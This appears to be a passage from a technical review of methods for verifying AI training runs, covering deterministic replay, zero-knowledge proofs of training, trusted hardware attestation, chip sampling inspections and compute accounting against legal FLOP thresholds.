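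The run stopped and restarted several times because of engineering problems. After each restart, the researchers compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those recorded before the interruption to confirm that training had resumed correctly. This is good evidence of determinism on one cluster, but it does not test reproducibility on other hardware.

To replay a step, an auditor needs the same text in the same order. Ordinary training software changes the order when the number of chips changes. OPEN-1B avoids this by arranging the entire dataset into one numbered series of text windows before dividing up the work. If there are $R$ chips, chip $r$ takes window $m$ whenever $m \bmod R = r$. Window 50 goes to chip 2 when there are 48 chips and would go to chip 18 if there were 32, but it would contain the same text and belong to the same step.

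The auditor must also add the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. In the main phase of the run, each chip added up the gradients from six small batches. The eight chips in each machine then added their totals in numerical order, and the six machines combined their results in pairs:

$$G = \big((g_0 + g_1) + (g_2 + g_3)\big) + (g_4 + g_5)$$

Here $g_0$ to $g_5$ are the gradients from the six machines. The auditor's single device does the work of all 48 chips one after another and adds the gradients in this pattern. This would not have worked with Nvidia's standard communication software, which sets the order of addition according to the size and layout of the cluster. When the researchers added the gradients on one device, the result differed from that software's by about one part in 10¹¹.

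The audit software runs on consumer Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple computers, but replaying the training is slow. Based on the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one machine, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a main-phase step that took the cluster 28 seconds, and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. A consumer device would take longer. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor who wants to check a step between two of them may first have to replay up to 99 others. Publishing a checkpoint at every step would avoid this, but each one is about 16 gigabytes with the optimizer state, and the full set would take up 1.3 petabytes.

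Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outside volunteers have replayed, so it is unknown how much of the run anyone has independently confirmed. Volunteers would need to coordinate, because if each picked steps at random, covering every step would take about 960,000 replays on average, or twelve times the number of steps.

### What reproducibility costs

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with ordinary PyTorch on the same model, data and hardware. The table shows how many tokens each version processed per second and, in brackets, how many times slower it was than ordinary PyTorch.

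| Software | One machine (8 chips) | Six machines (48 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, bfloat16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, bfloat16 | 23,600 (12.2) | 129,100 (8.8) |
| Reproducible, 8-bit integers | 42,100 (6.8) | 217,500 (5.2) |
| Reproducible, 8-bit integers, hash at every step | 40,000 (7.2) | 169,400 (6.7) |

Donaghy and colleagues report that their method takes about five times as long as ordinary PyTorch, but that figure is for six machines without hashing. The actual run hashed every step and took nearly seven times as long. Hashing added about six seconds per step regardless of the number of machines, because it required copying data from the GPUs to the main processor. The researchers expect that hashing on the GPUs would eliminate nearly all of this added time.

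The gap also narrows on six machines, partly because the cluster's slow network made ordinary PyTorch less efficient. On a faster network, the ratio would probably stay closer to the single-machine figures.

The researchers chose 8-bit integers to reduce the overhead. Integer addition also helps reproducibility because it is exact, so it gives the same sum in any order as long as the total doesn't overflow. But the lower precision made the model worse. Its final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the same model trained in bfloat16, a noticeable difference when the loss is about 2.6.

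Determinism on identical hardware adds far less overhead, reported at 1.6% to 8.2%. A chip only has to use the same order of operations every time, and that can be the order that is fastest on that chip. Reproducibility across different chips requires all of them to use a common order and give up features that the others lack. Much of the overhead probably comes from giving up the circuits that modern GPUs have for multiplying blocks of matrices, which are very fast but add floating-point numbers in a built-in order that can differ between models. This would also help explain why the overhead on the A100 in 2025 was only 67%, because Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary float32 training, which benefits less from those circuits.

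For the largest models, a fivefold slowdown would mean five times as many chips or five times as long, and companies are unlikely to accept that voluntarily. A regulator could much more easily demand an overhead of a few per cent, so it would do better to obtain some of the same chips as the trainer. Even with the same chips, a verifier with eight of them cannot exactly repeat a step from a cluster of 10,000 unless the trainer's software combined the gradients in an order that eight chips can reproduce. OPEN-1B's method does this, and the slowdown was modest for two or four machines. For six machines, which do not divide evenly into pairs of pairs, combining the gradients took 3.5 times as long as with Nvidia's software.

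### What an exact match settles

When a verifier requires an exact match, the trainer has no tolerance to exploit in the steps the verifier replays. Transcripts made of tiny updates, which passed the original proof-of-learning test, would fail. So would a transcript that replaced a single document in a large batch, even if the effect was smaller than ordinary hardware noise. In OPEN-1B, the hash also covers the gradients and the optimizer state, so it would reveal a change too small to alter the rounded weights. False data would pass only if it produced exactly the same gradients as the declared data, and even the closest substitutes that Suliman and colleagues constructed did not do so. The verifier also avoids the compute-heavy calibration runs that some tolerance-based methods require.

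OPEN-1B's auditors use the same library as the trainer, RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. A flaw or hidden function in RepOps could affect the original run and the replay in the same way, so the two would still match and the audit would miss it. A second library, written independently to follow the same order of operations, would make the check stronger.

Exact replay can't detect cheating in steps that nobody replays. A trainer could replace the weights with any others at one step, train honestly from there, and publish accurate hashes throughout. Only a replay of that one step would fail, so random checks are as likely to miss it with exact replay as with an ideal tolerance. If the record is published, someone could still find the false step years later. That might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it would matter less to a state that needs to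 hide a project for only a few months.

Exact replay can't reveal undeclared runs either, and it still conflicts with secrecy, because the auditor needs every input to the step. Unlike Gensyn, a company with a valuable model would not publish these inputs. It would have to admit auditors to a secure site or use cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the inputs. Some of these proofs also depend on deterministic training.

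## Checking a transcript without revealing the model

Replay and memorisation tests both expose the trainer's weights and data to the verifier, so even an honest trainer may refuse them.

A trainer can prove cryptographically to a verifier that it carried out a step correctly without disclosing the weights or the data, but producing such proofs takes far too much computation for large runs. With much less computation, the verifier can have steps replayed inside a sealed cluster that both sides trust, or rely on signed reports from protected hardware.

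### What a proof of a training step states

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secrets behind it. For a training step, the verifier sees a commitment $c_t$ to the weights before the step, a commitment $c_{t+1}$ to the weights after it, and a commitment to the dataset. The trainer proves that it knows weights $W_t$ and $W_{t+1}$ and a batch $B$ that meet four conditions:

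- $W_t$ matches $c_t$.
- $B$ comes from the committed dataset.
- $W_{t+1} = U(W_t, B)$, where $U$ is the declared training update.
- $W_{t+1}$ matches $c_{t+1}$.

The commitment at the end of one step is also the commitment at the start of the next, so the proofs form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model.

A false statement should pass only with negligible probability, a property called soundness. Cryptographers define secrecy using a simulator, a program that doesn't have the secrets. If the simulator can produce messages that nobody can feasibly tell apart from a real proof, a real proof does not reveal the secrets.

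If a trainer proved every step in this way, the verifier would need no tolerance and, unlike in sampled replay, would check every step. The proof would show that the trainer used the committed dataset, but not what that dataset contained. To rule out forbidden text, the trainer would have to prove something more, such as that a public filter had found none.

A proof also covers only what its program encodes. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested one public code base for proving a language model's outputs. They noticed that the proof was not tied to the values of the weights, so someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass. A verifier therefore has to inspect the proof software as carefully as the proofs.

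### Why proofs need exact arithmetic

There is a shortcut for checking a matrix multiplication. Suppose a trainer claims that $AB = C$. In Freivalds' algorithm, the verifier waits until the trainer has fixed $C$, picks a random vector $r$, and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}, \quad r = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

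Both sides equal (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the trainer had written 23 instead of 22, the right side would be (65, 143), and the claim would fail. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications, while the test takes $3n^2$. For matrices with 16,384 rows, the test needs about 5,500 times fewer multiplications.

Most proof systems for neural networks use a related method called sumcheck. It reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one random point, and the trainer can keep the matrices hidden behind commitments. For functions such as exponentials, which are hard to express as sums and products, the trainer proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

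These methods fail on floating-point numbers. $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ involve additions in different orders, so they round differently, and an honest trainer would fail the test. Proof systems therefore work in a finite field, usually the whole numbers up to some large prime, with the count starting again at zero when it reaches the prime. If the prime is 17, then 9 + 12 = 4. This arithmetic involves no rounding, so the order of operations makes no difference. The trainer first converts fractions to whole numbers, for example by multiplying them by 65,536 and dropping the fractional part, which turns 0.12345 into 8,090.

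The proof then describes a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. That may be acceptable for checking a single output of a model, but it is a problem for checking a transcript, because the GPU's rounding affected the logged checkpoints and the converted calculation leads to slightly different weights. A trainer could avoid the mismatch by doing the real training in whole-number arithmetic. OPEN-1B's training with 8-bit integers suggests that this could work, with some loss of model quality.

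### What proofs of training cost

*zkDL* (Haochen Sun and Hongyang Zhang, 2023) describes an early proof system for training deep networks, which proves one update at a time. Kaizen, presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), proves the whole run. At every step, the new proof also confirms that the previous proof was valid. However long the run, the latest proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes a verifier about a tenth of a second to check.

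Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoRA*, extended such proofs to large language models. They made the task easier by proving only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W$ unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to them:

$$W' = W + AB$$

The proof still has to follow the calculation forwards and backwards through the entire model. The table gives the developers' reported times, which were measured on different networks and hardware. The VeriLoRA times come from the earlier version of the work, *zkLoRA* (2025).

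| System | What the trainer updates | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL | All 10 million weights of an 8-layer network, 64 examples at a time | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | All 10 million weights of VGG-11, an image classifier, 16 examples at a time | 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | Small added matrices in language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, one example at a time | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 minutes for commitments |

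Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, reran its public code on a single A100 chip. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving a step took 45 seconds with a 64-token example and 327 seconds with a 2,048-token example. Checking the proof for the longer example took 47 seconds, although Liao and colleagues had reported times below four seconds. For a model with seven billion weights, proving took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the training step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much shorter times for LoRA, 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips. But according to Xia and colleagues, it doesn't give the size of the model, so the results are hard to compare.

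Proving the whole training process also takes work proportional to the number of steps, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out. At 327 seconds per example, proving a fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples would take 38 days on one chip. A trainer could spread the work over more chips, but if proving is 11,100 times slower than training, keeping up would take 11,100 proving chips for every training chip.

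Proving is slow for several reasons. AI chips are fast because they do arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, including each layer's outputs and all the gradients, and these take up far more space than the model. A single LoRA step for a model with seven billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software processes one layer at a time. The trainer must also commit to all these values and later open the commitments at random points. In the 13-billion-weight tests, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 12 seconds regardless of example length, but opening those to intermediate values took ten times longer for 2,048 tokens than for 64.

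Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM, a system for proving the outputs of language models. Some of the changes saved time, but others added enough that the total time fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Specialised chips might do better, but only three of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed reported tests on machine-learning tasks, and those tests used an older type of image network.

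### Proving a property of the finished model

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid most of this expense by leaving training out of the proof. The trainer proves only that the finished model gets a certain score:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss on a text, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
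4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score.

Because the trainer commits before seeing the texts, it can't tune the model to them. The amount of computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took. For texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking took less than half a second. These times cover only the network's main operations, which the researchers benchmarked separately. As in other systems, the proof applies to a copy of the model converted to whole numbers.

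For example, a regulator could use this method to confirm that a secret model refuses dangerous requests in a set of test prompts. But the score doesn't show how the trainer arrived at the weights. A model trained on licensed books and one trained on stolen copies could get the same score, as could models trained with very different amounts of compute. The method's best evidence about training data comes from a memorisation test, in which the auditor checks whether the model's loss on a particular document is suspiciously low. The auditor must already have the document, and a low loss suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model trained on it.

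A proof of a model's outputs leaves even the model's size uncertain. Xia and colleagues warn that a company can choose weights that make a large network behave like a much smaller one, and the proof will still pass. Answering questions about data, compute and procedure therefore requires checking the training run itself.

### A design for checking very large runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only small, randomly chosen parts of a run, which would make such a check practical. It also proposes proving the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed. The design is for pretraining dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

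Before training, the trainer writes a specification of one complete training step. It lists every operation with its dimensions, the number formats, the order of additions, the random seed and the messages that the machines exchange. The trainer keeps this document secret and publishes only

$$h_{\text{commit}} = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\|\, R(\text{dataset}) \,\|\, R(W_0)\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash, $R$ is the root of a Merkle tree, $W_0$ is the starting weights, and $\|$ joins strings. Outsiders can work out the number of layers and the rough size of the model, but little else about its design. This answers Baker and colleagues' earlier objection that existing zero-knowledge proof systems would expose the architecture.

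The trainer then gives an opening proof. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. Until then, the trainer has only stated what it intends to do. It can't prepare this step in advance because it doesn't know which examples the auditor will pick.

At every training step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer, such as the layer's input and output. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion weights, they hash about 35 gigabytes per step. The trainer publishes the hashes in a chain and stores the weights from the most recent steps, which take up about 810 gigabytes per step.

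All the evidence described so far comes from the trainer, who could invent a consistent set of hashes for a calculation that never took place. The design therefore includes a network device, owned by the auditor, that copies the messages passing between the trainer's machines and publishes hashes of them. Such devices could also help to reveal undeclared work. As an interim measure, the trainer's own network cards could hash the messages and sign the results, which is easier to install but also easier for a well-resourced trainer to subvert.

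The auditor can then demand proofs of sampled steps. In the version that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyse formally, the auditor commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after the chain of hashes is final. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers to check. The trainer repeats the relevant calculation on its own GPUs and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a public checking program on secret inputs and proves that the program accepted them. The checking program confirms that each number matches the published hashes, including those from the network where they apply, and recalculates the selected numbers using the GPU's rounding rules.

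The design reduces the work of proving by checking only a small sample of each matrix's entries. One multiplication in each layer of the 405-billion-weight model produces about 33.5 million entries, each the sum of 16,384 products. At an estimated 90 algebraic constraints per product, proving every entry would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. Proving the 4,605 entries that the design samples takes about 7 × 10⁹. At that rate, proving a full step would take 1,024 GPUs around seven hours.

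Finally, the trainer can commit in advance to limits on the run. Each step proof then updates a running total, such as the number of FLOP so far, and shows that it is still within the limit:

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}, \qquad F(t) \le F_{\max}$$

The trainer could make similar commitments about procedure, such as using no reinforcement learning, or about data, such as keeping the share of documents flagged by a public classifier below some level. These limits constrain what a training run does, which is at best indirect evidence of its purpose.

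### What the sampled proofs would catch

If 1% of the numbers in a matrix are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random samples miss all of them is

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 8 \times 10^{-21}$$

This agrees with Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figure of about 10⁻²⁰. But the protection weakens quickly when fewer numbers are wrong. If 0.1% of the numbers are wrong, the samples miss all of them 1% of the time, and if 0.01% are wrong, 63% of the time. For the output of the attention layers, which is harder to check, the design uses only 500 samples, so even if 1% of the numbers were wrong, the samples would miss all of them 0.7% of the time.

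These probabilities apply only to matrices the auditor checks, and most would never be checked. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,610 checks for a run of 100,000 steps, of which 10,000 each cover a single operation and only ten cover a full step. If the auditor spreads the checks at random, a particular step has about a 10% chance of receiving any check. A trainer who tampered with a single step would probably avoid detection, as with sampled replay.

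Widespread cheating is much easier to find. Suppose a trainer uses $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, so that a share $1 - 1/\alpha$ of the steps run on undeclared data. If the auditor opens the inputs of $Q$ random steps, the chance of detection is

$$1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

Seven openings give a 99% chance of catching a trainer who doubled the data. The same chance requires 49 openings if the trainer added 10% more data, and about 4,600 if the trainer added 0.1% more. The design is therefore better suited to enforcing a limit on total compute than to excluding a small amount of forbidden text.

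### How far the design is from use

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2–10% to the trainer's costs. On a run costing $100 million, the suggested checks would cost another $326,000. These are design estimates, since nobody has built the system.

The largest part of the overhead, 1.6–8.2%, comes from making training deterministic. The researchers measured this on a model with seven billion weights and eight chips, and it rose as they lengthened the training texts from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The other part, 0.5–1.5% for hashing, assumes software that nobody has written yet. They estimate 1.6–3.3% for a simpler version. Neither figure accounts for tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the work of a single layer. In the researchers' tests, the settings that made this kind of communication between chips deterministic cut its bandwidth by 64–89%. They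 expect custom software could avoid most of the loss.

They list 13 open problems and think a deployable prototype is possible in about 36 months. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include several of the largest open models. The network device cannot monitor traffic between chips inside one machine. The proofs also require an exact match, so an honest trainer would sometimes fail the check because chips occasionally flip a bit without warning. This might happen 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size. A dishonest trainer could try to pass off deliberate changes as such faults.

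Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the procedure for computing gradients by working backwards through the network, for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic of real GPUs. That claim fits the evidence. zkDL proved updates to a network with ten million weights, and VeriLoRA's proofs follow the gradients back through models with up to 13 billion, but both used whole-number approximations, and VeriLoRA updated only the small added matrices. These two systems, which the paper cites, do contradict its shorter summary of the problem, which taken literally says that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a million parameters or more. Peigné-Lefebvre's team regards proving backpropagation as its riskiest milestone, because a fundamental obstacle would force it to redesign the protocol.

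### Replaying steps in a sealed cluster

A verifier does not need cryptographic proofs if the checks run on a machine that can access the secrets but outputs only the result. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Shavit suggested the two sides agree on a neutral cluster they both trust and run the checks there.

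The trainer would bring the transcript to the site, and the cluster would replay a random selection of steps. Only the verdict would leave the site. A verdict of pass or fail conveys at most one bit of information, so a thousand verdicts would reveal almost nothing about a model with billions of weights. The cluster could use any of the replay methods, with or without a tolerance, and would need only enough chips to repeat the sampled steps.

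This arrangement requires both sides to trust a building and its contents rather than mathematics. The trainer must believe that no copy of the weights can leave through a hidden transmitter, a bribed technician or a storage drive that nobody wiped. The verifier must believe that the chips and software really perform the replay and don't simply report success. Both can read the software, but chips are much harder to inspect, so each side would have reason to worry about chips supplied by the other. The two sides could buy more chips than they need, choose at random which to install, and take some of the rest apart. Ansari cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level of assurance includes destructive testing of hardware samples, but the framework's creators consider that level not yet feasible.

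A sealed cluster also checks only what the trainer brings to it, so the commitments must date from the time of the run.

### Attestation by the trainer's own chips

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents other software on the machine cannot read or change, even if the machine's owner controls that software. It can run a checking program on the trainer's premises, so the weights never have to leave. Through attestation, the chip also tells outsiders which program it ran:

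1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its internal software carries the manufacturer's signature.
3. The chip hashes the program that it loads into the protected area.
4. It signs a report containing this hash, to which the program can add hashes of its inputs and outputs.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of the agreed program.

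Many ordinary processors and Nvidia's H100 offer this feature. In principle, a trainer could run all of training in protected mode and have the chips sign the transcript. Ansari, citing earlier work, reports that GPU protection did not yet extend across several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would support this. Protected areas on ordinary processors are too small and slow for training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports a test in which training an image model took 211 seconds with a processor's protected area and 6.8 seconds on unprotected hardware.

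*Trusting What You Cannot See* avoids this problem for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. The provider trains at full speed on ordinary GPUs and commits to intermediate results at regular intervals. These divide the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The customer then picks some blocks, and a protected area on an ordinary processor replays them. The customer learns only whether the blocks passed, and never sees the weights.

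Smaller blocks are faster to check but slow training more. For a language model with 14 billion weights, blocks of four layers and 16 steps took about two minutes each to check and made training take 11% longer. Blocks of two layers and four steps took 30 seconds each to check but made training take 28% longer, because the provider had to hash and store results more often. The provider also had to keep 179 to 304 gigabytes of intermediate results for every 2,048 training examples. These overheads are much larger than those of the June 2026 design, but the researchers measured them on a working system.

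The processor rounds differently from the GPU, so the replay has to tolerate some difference in the results. When the researchers used the same method to check a model's outputs, the errors in bfloat16 were too large for a meaningful guarantee, and they needed float32. Like Liu and Sharma, they assume that nobody can break into the protected area.

That assumption is reasonable for a company renting computers from a cloud provider, which could lose customers and has little reason to take its own chips apart. But under a treaty, the party being inspected owns the chips and keeps them in its own buildings, and it may have a national laboratory and years to study them. It can measure a chip's power use and timing to work out its secret key, or disturb the chip's power supply to cause errors it can exploit. Ansari points out that researchers have repeatedly defeated Intel's SGX, a widely used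 protected environment, with attacks such as Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. A state that extracted a chip's signing key could sign reports about programs that had never run, and a verifier couldn't distinguish them from genuine ones.

Attestation also requires both sides to trust the manufacturer, because a manufacturer could issue extra keys or approve altered internal software. A government might suspect a foreign manufacturer of doing this for the manufacturer's own government. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid relying on special AI chips partly for this reason, since only a few companies make them.

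Ansari thinks commercial attestation still falls well short of what a treaty would need, though the gap is narrowing. One proposal is to put a separate security processor in a sealed enclosure that erases its keys if anyone opens it. Its designers think a high level of physical security could take several years to achieve. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms in general would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow six to ten years for hardware designed for verification. Ansari argues that no chip can be made completely tamper-proof, so the standard should be that tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections. An inspector would then have to visit the chips regularly to check their seals.

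## Checking compute claims and finding undeclared training

A true transcript shows how much computing one run took, but not what else the company trained. To rule out a hidden run, a verifier needs evidence about everything the company's chips did, and some assurance that it knows about all the chips.

### Counting the operations in a run

For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, training takes approximately

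$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. When the network processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Computing the gradients takes about four more, because the software has to work out how the loss changes with each layer's inputs as well as with its weights. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, such as comparing tokens with each other in the attention layers.

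A verifier can read both numbers from a transcript. For OPEN-1B, the model that Gensyn published with its complete training record, the calculation is

$$6 \times (1.61 \times 10^{9}) \times (400 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.9 \times 10^{21}$$

The chips may perform more operations than this. To save memory, trainers often discard intermediate results and recompute them later to calculate the gradients. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises the factor from six to eight. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish model FLOP, which count each required operation once, from hardware FLOP, which count every operation the chip executes. A run of 8 × 10²⁴ model FLOP could involve nearly 1.1 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP, so a rule with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP has to specify which count applies.

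The total also depends on where a run begins. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer could describe the parts of one large run as several unrelated small ones. To prevent this, a verifier can require a chain of trust back to random weights, as in the original proof-of-learning protocol, and add up the FLOP of every run in that chain.

### Legal thresholds

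The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2,600 times as much as OPEN-1B took. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

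US Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the same threshold determines which developers must publish safety information.

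Under all these rules, the developer calculates its own training compute. A regulator can compare that figure with public estimates, but the rules don't require anyone to replay the training or inspect the chips.

### Sampling chips for traces of training

Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips keep evidence of what they train. At random moments, a chip's built-in software briefly pauses the chip, copies the model weights in its memory and hashes the copy. The chip stores the hash where only the built-in software can write, and the trainer keeps the copied weights. The timing is random because a trainer who could predict it could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only part of the model.

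Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They confirm each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For every hash, the trainer has to present a declared transcript. The two sides then check in a sealed cluster that the training described in the transcript produces weights that match the hash. If no transcript matches, the chip took part in an undeclared run. The trainer needs transcripts for small runs too, since a fragment of a model doesn't reveal how large the run was.

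The number of chips to inspect depends on how many of them a forbidden run would occupy. Let $H$ be the FLOP limit, $C$ the number of chips a company owns, $a$ the FLOP that each can perform in a day, and $T$ the length of the run in days. The run needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability $H/(aTC)$. If each chip takes $f$ snapshots a day on average and inspectors come every $T_m$ days, a chip that took part has recorded at least one snapshot with probability $1 - e^{-fT_m}$. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance $q$ that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run. To catch the run with probability $p$, inspectors must sample at least $s$ chips on each visit:

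$$q = (1 - e^{-fT_m}) \times \frac{H}{aTC}, \qquad s = \frac{T_m}{T} \times \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

The factor $T_m/T$ reduces the number because a long run gives inspectors several chances to catch it.

Shavit projected that training a model with a trillion weights would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spread over a year, that would occupy about 4,000 H100 chips at full capacity. If the company owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen one has about a 4% chance of having taken part. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, 95% of the chips involved would hold a snapshot. Inspecting about 60 randomly chosen chips a year would then give a 90% chance of catching the run. The table shows how quickly the number of chips to inspect rises for smaller runs and larger stocks of chips.

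| Size of run | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | If the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures apply to catching a trainer who uses at least twice the limit. A snapshot from the first $H$ operations doesn't prove a violation, because the trainer might have stopped there.

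Several companies could also pool their chips, especially if a government told them to. An international verifier would then have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. Shavit calculated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would mean about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Ten million is probably too low by now, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of chips, so 30 million chips would require about 700 inspectors, which would still be a modest organisation by the standards of arms control.

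The main criticism is that the scheme, like attestation, relies on the security of the chips. Shavit conceded that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat it, and counted on inspectors to find the damage. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this, partly because chip designers have commercial reasons to put speed first. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

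The scheme also needs a way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable method and proposed exempting some chips from logging until somebody finds one. A company could train on exempt chips, so the scheme's guarantee covers only the chips the company submits to monitoring.

### Compute accounting and its slack

In compute accounting, the verifier compares the work a company declares with the work its chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer who wants to prove that it has never trained a model above some FLOP threshold. The developer lets the verifier check all the jobs in its data centres, including those unrelated to training, and shows that together they use up the available capacity.

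As well as checking the declared training runs, a verifier has to replay samples of the computing declared as serving customers, because a developer could hide training there. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a developer who reports that 80% of a data centre's computing goes to serving customers and 20% to training, when the whole site is working on one large training run.

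Even honest accounts don't add up to the chips' theoretical maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of the maximum that they achieve. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. About 50% is common in training. One way to allow for this is to calculate how much chip time the declared work would have taken if the company had run it efficiently:

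$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared model FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per chip-hour} \times u}$$

Here $u$ is the highest utilisation that the verifier thinks the company could have reached.

Suppose a company declares 35% utilisation but achieves 45%. It can finish the declared work in 35/45 of the time, or about 78%, which leaves 22% unaccounted for. With 10,000 H100s, the declared work for a 30-day month comes to about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips can complete it in 23.3 days and perform another 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the remaining 6.7 days. After four months, the hidden work exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for a single model.

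If the verifier assumes 45% and the company runs at 35%, the same formula makes an honest company appear to be hiding 22% of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest basing $u$ on what similar clusters have achieved and offering companies technical help to reach it. That would narrow the margin of error but not remove it. They conclude that such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing.

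An electricity meter seems to offer a more direct count, because every operation uses energy. The total energy a machine draws is

$$E = r_{\text{dec}}\, C_{\text{dec}} + r_{\text{cov}}\, C_{\text{cov}} + E_0$$

where $C_{\text{dec}}$ and $C_{\text{cov}}$ are the numbers of declared and covert operations, $r_{\text{dec}}$ and $r_{\text{cov}}$ are the average energy that each kind takes, and $E_0$ covers everything else, such as idle power and cooling. The meter shows only $E$. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, none of which an outside meter can see. Suppose a declared operation might take anything from 1.0 to 1.4 picojoules. If it actually takes 1.0, the verifier still has to accept a reading high enough for 1.4. The difference of 0.4 is enough for one covert operation at 0.8 picojoules for every two declared ones.

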